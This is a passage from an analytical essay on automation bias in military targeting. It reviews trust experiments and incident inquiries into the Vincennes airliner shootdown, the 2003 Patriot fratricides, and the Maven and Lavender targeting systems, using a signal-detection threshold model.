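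Participants were wrong about the robot, and following it made their answers much worse. Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust and suggest that people might have noticed the robot's unreliability because it disagreed so often. But participants received no feedback, and the disagreements were weak evidence that the robot was unreliable. Even with a robot that was right 75% of the time and whose errors were independent of the student's, a student would expect about 4.7 disagreements in 12 rounds and would see six or more about 30% of the time. The experiment shows that people will trust an untested adviser in a grave decision, but not whether they would keep trusting one they had seen fail.

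Participants were less likely to change an answer from "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may resist advice to harm more than advice to hold back. Ordinary caution in the first answer could produce the same pattern. A participant who used a cutoff of 0.3 instead of 0 and gave both kinds of advice equal weight would change 52% of contradicted "civilian" answers and 65% of contradicted "enemy" answers.

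### Studies with military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) comes closer to an actual targeting decision. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, the researchers built a replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion.

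*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same research. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns against relying on a single study.

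This design measures which of two sources of advice people trust more. If officers approved 90% of strikes recommended by analysts and 80% of those recommended by software, they might be approving too many of both. They might also be right to prefer the analysts, if the analysts make fewer mistakes.

The effect can also be stronger at high collateral damage without any change in trust. Suppose an officer believes, regardless of the payoff ratio, that analysts identify a target correctly 95% of the time and software 85% of the time. At a ratio of 2/3, the officer needs only a 40% chance of a target and approves both recommendations. At a ratio of 9, the officer needs a 90% chance and approves only the analysts' recommendation.

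In 2024, the Australian researchers Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues ran experiments in which participants chose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen (*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). They found that the AI had almost no effect, and that the labels made no significant difference in simple scenes where participants trusted their own eyes. This result is compatible with good use of the aid, since an operator with a high d' should seldom change a decision because of a label. Labels such as "person" or "vehicle" also give operators little information about whether something is a lawful target.

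Advice can also change what people value. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with a robot or human assistant. The cadets then faced an imaginary wartime choice between saving soldiers and saving civilians. When the assistant advised minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot and 10 of the 21 with a human changed their answer. When the assistant then advised protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again.

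There was no correct answer, so these changes are not evidence for or against automation bias. In a targeting decision, this kind of advice would change the payoff ratio and so move both contingent cutoffs in the same direction. A researcher who looked only at the final decisions could mistake that shift for a change in how much people trusted the aid's labels.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed serving officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what shapes their trust in AI for strategic decisions. The survey measured attitudes, and Wang and colleagues found with the rifle-mounted aid that people's beliefs about an aid's reliability can be a poor guide to how much they rely on it.

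### Measuring whether the weight is right

If a person changes their answer after receiving advice, the advice outweighed their first judgement, provided they would not have changed it anyway. The aircraft surveys can't show whether they would have, because respondents who received no advice were not able to answer again. A better control group would look at the same image a second time and answer again without advice.

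Researchers would also need participants' d' and unaided cutoffs to judge whether they gave the advice the right weight. Both can be calculated from the first answers in the main task. A single accuracy figure from a few easy practice rounds is a poor substitute for these measures.

The adviser needs known hit and false alarm rates, and respondents need a fair chance to learn them. Random advice has a correct weight of zero, so an experiment that uses it can detect overuse but not disuse. Researchers could state the rates or reveal the right answer after each round. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment by Yu and colleagues in which participants classified products with an aid's help and then found out whether each product was faulty. Researchers would also have to check whether the adviser and respondents tend to make mistakes on the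 same images, because advice that overlaps with respondents' own evidence deserves less weight.

Researchers would also need to set the base rate and the payoffs, for example by deducting more points for shooting down a friendly aircraft than for missing an enemy. They could then calculate the best contingent cutoffs from the formula. To estimate the cutoffs people actually used, they should report changes from "friend" to "enemy" separately from changes in the other direction, each as a share of the rounds in which that change was possible.

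Ten rounds per person are too few to reliably estimate how often an individual follows wrong advice. Random advice contradicts a respondent in about five of those rounds, which may leave only two or three chances to follow wrong advice. Pooling the answers gives a group average, but that average could come from a mixture of people who always follow the advice and people who never do.

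## Reports from deployed systems

Military inquiries can establish much about a single engagement, even when the base rate and payoffs are unknown. The best-documented cases are an airliner that a US warship shot down in 1988 and two friendly aircraft that Patriot missile batteries shot down in 2003. Much less is public about the targeting software that armed forces have used in Gaza and Iran.

### An airliner mistaken for a fighter

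On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and displays its measurements to the crew. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), drew on the ship's data tapes, which show an aircraft that climbed steadily from take-off and sent only a Mode III transponder code, the kind airliners use.

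The crew, however, believed that the aircraft was a descending F-14. An operator who queried its transponder saw a military Mode II reply, with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The device used for the query did not follow a moving aircraft automatically. The operator had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared, and the device stayed set to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds. Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. After the Mode II reply, a colleague tagged the track "F-14" on the ship's large screen. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, another operator began calling out that it was descending, although it was still climbing.

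Captain Will Rogers was directing a gun battle with Iranian speedboats at the time. He had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and General George Crist, the regional commander, put the time for the final decision at less than a minute. The large screens could not show altitude in real time. The air-defence officer advising Rogers had the correct altitude on a console in front of him, but relied on the spoken reports. One officer told Rogers that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. The aircraft did not answer repeated radio warnings. Rogers had intended to fire when it was 20 miles away, but waited until it was about ten miles away.

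### Whether Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) says that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Kahn and colleagues repeat the claim in the West Point study and use it to show the harm algorithm aversion can do.

The official investigation does not support this. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that Aegis "was never advertised as being capable of identifying the type of aircraft". People still made that judgement, and an operator on the Vincennes labelled the airliner "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast.

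Aegis therefore supplied evidence but did not label the aircraft a non-target. The evidence favoured an airliner but was not conclusive. Fogarty called Mode III the least reliable of the transponder codes because any aircraft can send it. Iranian military aircraft had also used every mode and had sometimes followed airline routes. The crew attached another aircraft's signal to the track and misreported the track's altitude. These were serious errors, but not algorithm aversion, because Aegis had given no advice about what kind of aircraft this was.

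### Why the captain fired

The altitude error has several possible explanations. Fogarty thought the operator might have confused altitude with range. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who expects an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit that expectation.

*The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy history, gives another account of the altitude error. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the computer had given the old number to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. When Rogers asked about 4474, he received correct information about the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty's timeline shows an operator briefly selecting track 4474, which was at a range of 110 miles and a speed of 448 knots, close to the 445 knots that the Vincennes later reported for its target. But Fogarty concluded that the ships' data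 link had not mixed up the tracks. If Cox is right, neither a misplaced cutoff nor misplaced trust explains the error.

The threshold model offers four explanations for the decision to fire, and the record contains some support for each.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Too little weight on the system's data | The consoles showed a climbing aircraft | Which figures Rogers and his senior officers looked at |
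| Too much weight on a label | Almost nobody questioned the "F-14" tag | How often such identifications were right |
| An inflated base rate | Intelligence warnings for that weekend, F-14s newly moved to Bandar Abbas, a gun battle in progress | How likely Rogers thought an attack was |
| A very low payoff ratio | The captain's duty to protect his ship, and the attack on the USS Stark a year earlier | How Rogers weighed his crew against a possible airliner |

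Crowe's reasoning fits the last explanation best. He argued that without the F-14 tag the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. In the model's terms, both contingent cutoffs were so low that the label made no difference. At a payoff ratio of 1/20, for example, an operator should engage anything with more than about a 5% chance of being a target. Fogarty, who had the same tapes, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

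The report's figures show how much a base rate can depend on the way people count. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. A crew that judged by those challenges would put the odds at more than 60 to 1 in favour of a military aircraft. But the Oman control centre handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in one week that July. At that rate, about 60 airliners a month would pass through for every Iranian military aircraft that the ships challenged.

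The two estimates of the odds differ by a factor of about 3,800, which would move the cutoff of an operator with a d' of 2 by 4.1 standard deviations. The right base rate for Rogers's decision was how often an aircraft that took off from Bandar Abbas towards his ship during a gun battle was attacking. Neither estimate measures that rate, which nobody knew.

A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same aircraft and heard the same F-14 identification. According to Cox, its captain, David Carlson, judged the contact to be an airliner because it was climbing gradually and sent out no fighter radar signals. Fogarty recorded instead that Carlson considered the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would not bring it close to the Sides. Carlson may therefore have discriminated better than Rogers, or may have had less to lose from a miss. He did not pass his assessment on to Rogers because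 he assumed that the Vincennes, with its more advanced system, had the better picture.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is a US Army air defence system that classifies the objects its radar tracks. It can fire automatically or wait for the crew to authorise each shot. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen.

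The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen showing an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They queried it for a friendly reply and received none, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power without alerting the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded they had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

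Patriot already used the lack of a friendly reply as one of its criteria for classifying a track as a missile, so the query was not an independent check. A crew that took the silence as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the X-rays. The battery also lacked the codes for a second type of friendly reply that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The crew's own d' for this object may therefore have been close to zero.

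If Patriot's operators had only the system's label to go on, their best decision depended only on the payoffs and on how often the label was right. The British board of inquiry found Patriot's criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile far too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, an Army study of the system's human factors, adds that operational tests had revealed classification errors, but operators' training did not mention them, and users went on believing that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

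This makes it hard to tell automation bias from bad information. Operators who believe that an aid almost never gives false alarms should follow nearly all of its "target" labels, and the fault then lies with whoever failed to tell them its error rate. Hawley describes automation bias among Patriot operators and cites a culture of "trusting the system without question". But the published accounts do not record how accurate this crew thought the label was, so they do not show whether the crew gave it more weight than they believed it deserved.

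The crew's skills may also have been a problem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing that said Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of their skills for tracking aircraft had atrophied. The British board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the object had been a missile, and the crew had been trained to engage early.

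After an earlier incident, Patriot commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before firing. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) explains how this safeguard failed. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and an officer at battalion level ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so a launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

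*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that military investigators attributed the shootdown to Patriot operators. Hawley's account makes it doubtful that anyone decided to engage. If no one did, there is no threshold to estimate. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a judgment Hawley considered hindsight.

The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a procedure, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. The order amounted to a very strict threshold for firing, but no more Iraqi missiles came, so nobody found out how many the batteries would have failed to engage.

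### A high sensitivity and many wrong engagements

Of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the invasion, Hawley counts nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18% were mistakes. Even units that discriminate well can have such a share of mistakes when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, as they did here. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reports that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same period, more than 4,000 for each missile engaged.

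Two mistakes in 41,000 sorties give a false engagement rate of about 0.005%. With all nine missiles counted as hits and the usual small-sample correction, this implies a d' of about 5.5. That is far above any value in the running example, yet nearly one engagement in five was against a friend. The estimate is rough, because many sorties never came near a Patriot battery while others passed several. It also describes the whole system, including the software, rather than the operators' own ability.

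Kahn and colleagues argue in the 2024 brief that the Army's training and doctrine biased Patriot crews towards trusting the system, while the Navy's biased Aegis crews towards human judgement. The Patriot inquiries support their conclusion about the Army. Their conclusion about the Navy relies partly on the claim that Aegis identified the airliner correctly, and one of the brief's own examples counts against that conclusion. The brief quotes a 1991 Navy training manual which told crews that, if time was short and no correct friendly reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew that follows this rule treats the lack of a friendly reply as decisive, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

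### Maven and Lavender

The Maven Smart System is US software that combines computer vision with other data to help identify targets. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues summarise others' reports about it. Before 2026, 20 people using Maven in an Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively, so information that once took hours or days to reach senior commanders took minutes. US forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time.

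These reports cover speed and staffing, but not Maven's hit and false alarm rates, how often officers rejected its suggestions, or how many of those rejections were correct. If 20 people handled as many targets as 2,000 had, they had a hundredth of the staff time for each. The reports do not show whether this left officers less time for checking, which would lower their d', or whether the software mostly saved time on gathering and passing on data.

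The Israeli military used software called Lavender to search databases for suspected militants in Gaza. Accounts conflict on how carefully people reviewed its output. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that one intelligence officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. Abraham's sources said they knew that about one in ten of the system's identifications was wrong. The Israeli military replied that its analysts must examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by Dwoskin, think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably incorrect. They say the military's use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders would accept.

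The two accounts disagree about review times and concern different parts of the decision. Abraham's account concerns the reviewers' sensitivity (d'), since someone who checks only a target's sex will not notice that a man is a civilian. The other account concerns the threshold that commanders set for the aid. Hurried reviews and a low threshold may both have occurred, and each would lead to more attacks on civilians.

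If the figure of one in ten is right and the reviewers added no information, each approved target had about a 90% chance of being a militant. That is well above the 40% required at a payoff ratio of 2/3, and equal to the 90% required at a ratio of 9. But 90% is an average, and if commanders lowered the threshold to find more targets, the additional ones would have been less likely to be militants. The calculation also leaves out bystanders, whose deaths make even an attack on a correctly identified militant less valuable.

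Neither account includes review logs, so readers cannot tell whether reviewers trusted the label too much, lacked time to find independent evidence, or applied a payoff ratio their commanders had approved.

### What the rules require of operators

The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also calls for training and realistic testing. It does not specify how well an operator must tell targets from non-targets, or how much more or less an operator may rely on an aid than its accuracy warrants.

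Patriot had to operate under "positive human control", a requirement that Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials could claim to meet it with little more than a person sitting at the control station.

International texts mention automation bias. Kahn and colleagues quote the Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. It calls for personnel to understand their systems' capabilities and limits well enough to mitigate the risk of automation bias. A provisional text from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 calls on states to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Neither passage gives a measure of the bias or an acceptable level.

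Neither passage mentions disuse. A state could reduce automation bias by teaching operators to reject more "target" labels, but in the running example, an operator with a d' of 1 and the aid can then perform worse together than the aid alone. A measurable standard would need to cover both errors and include the operator's sensitivity.

Governments have discussed these weapons at UN talks in Geneva since 2014. The expert group that produced the provisional text had a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding in advance what kind, so the text left open whether any rules would be legally binding.

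### What incident reports leave out

Inquiries usually begin because something has gone wrong, so they give a distorted picture of operators. In the running example, an operator with a d' of 2 who follows the best policy makes 35 mistaken attacks per 1,000 objects. Twenty of these attacks follow a "target" label and 15 go against a "non-target" label. An investigator who saw only those 35 cases might diagnose automation bias in the 20 and algorithm aversion in the 15, although the operator gave every label its proper weight. The operator also rejects 34 false "target" labels, but correct refusals seldom lead to an inquiry. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in the 1991 Gulf War, but gives no count.

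Researchers also cannot estimate d' or a cutoff from a single engagement, because both require many decisions about objects whose identity the researcher knows. From the unusually detailed Vincennes tapes, investigators could reconstruct what many of the console operators did, but they could not reconstruct the most important part, the console actions of Rogers and his two senior officers. The Defense Science Board found that data on the Patriot cases were often too limited to establish the exact causes.

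Secrecy also limits the evidence. The published Vincennes report omits most of the rules of engagement, which would help estimate the payoffs. According to Cox, the first public version also left out that the ship had entered Iranian waters. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot remains classified.

Incident reports are much better at revealing causes of failure that nobody thought to model than at showing how often those failures happen. The threshold model has no term for a device that keeps listening to the wrong place, or for a launcher that fires because of an order to prepare it. One well-documented case is enough to show that such a failure can happen.

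Military exercises could supply some of the missing numbers. Fogarty recommended that the Navy fly some of its target drones on airliner-like routes during live missile exercises. The organisers would know what every object was and could record decisions not to fire as well as shots, so with enough trials they could estimate a crew's d' and both of its cutoffs. Exercises had already revealed one of the failures behind the Patriot shootdowns. The Defense Science Board notes that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed poorly in many of them before the war, and the Board was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix.
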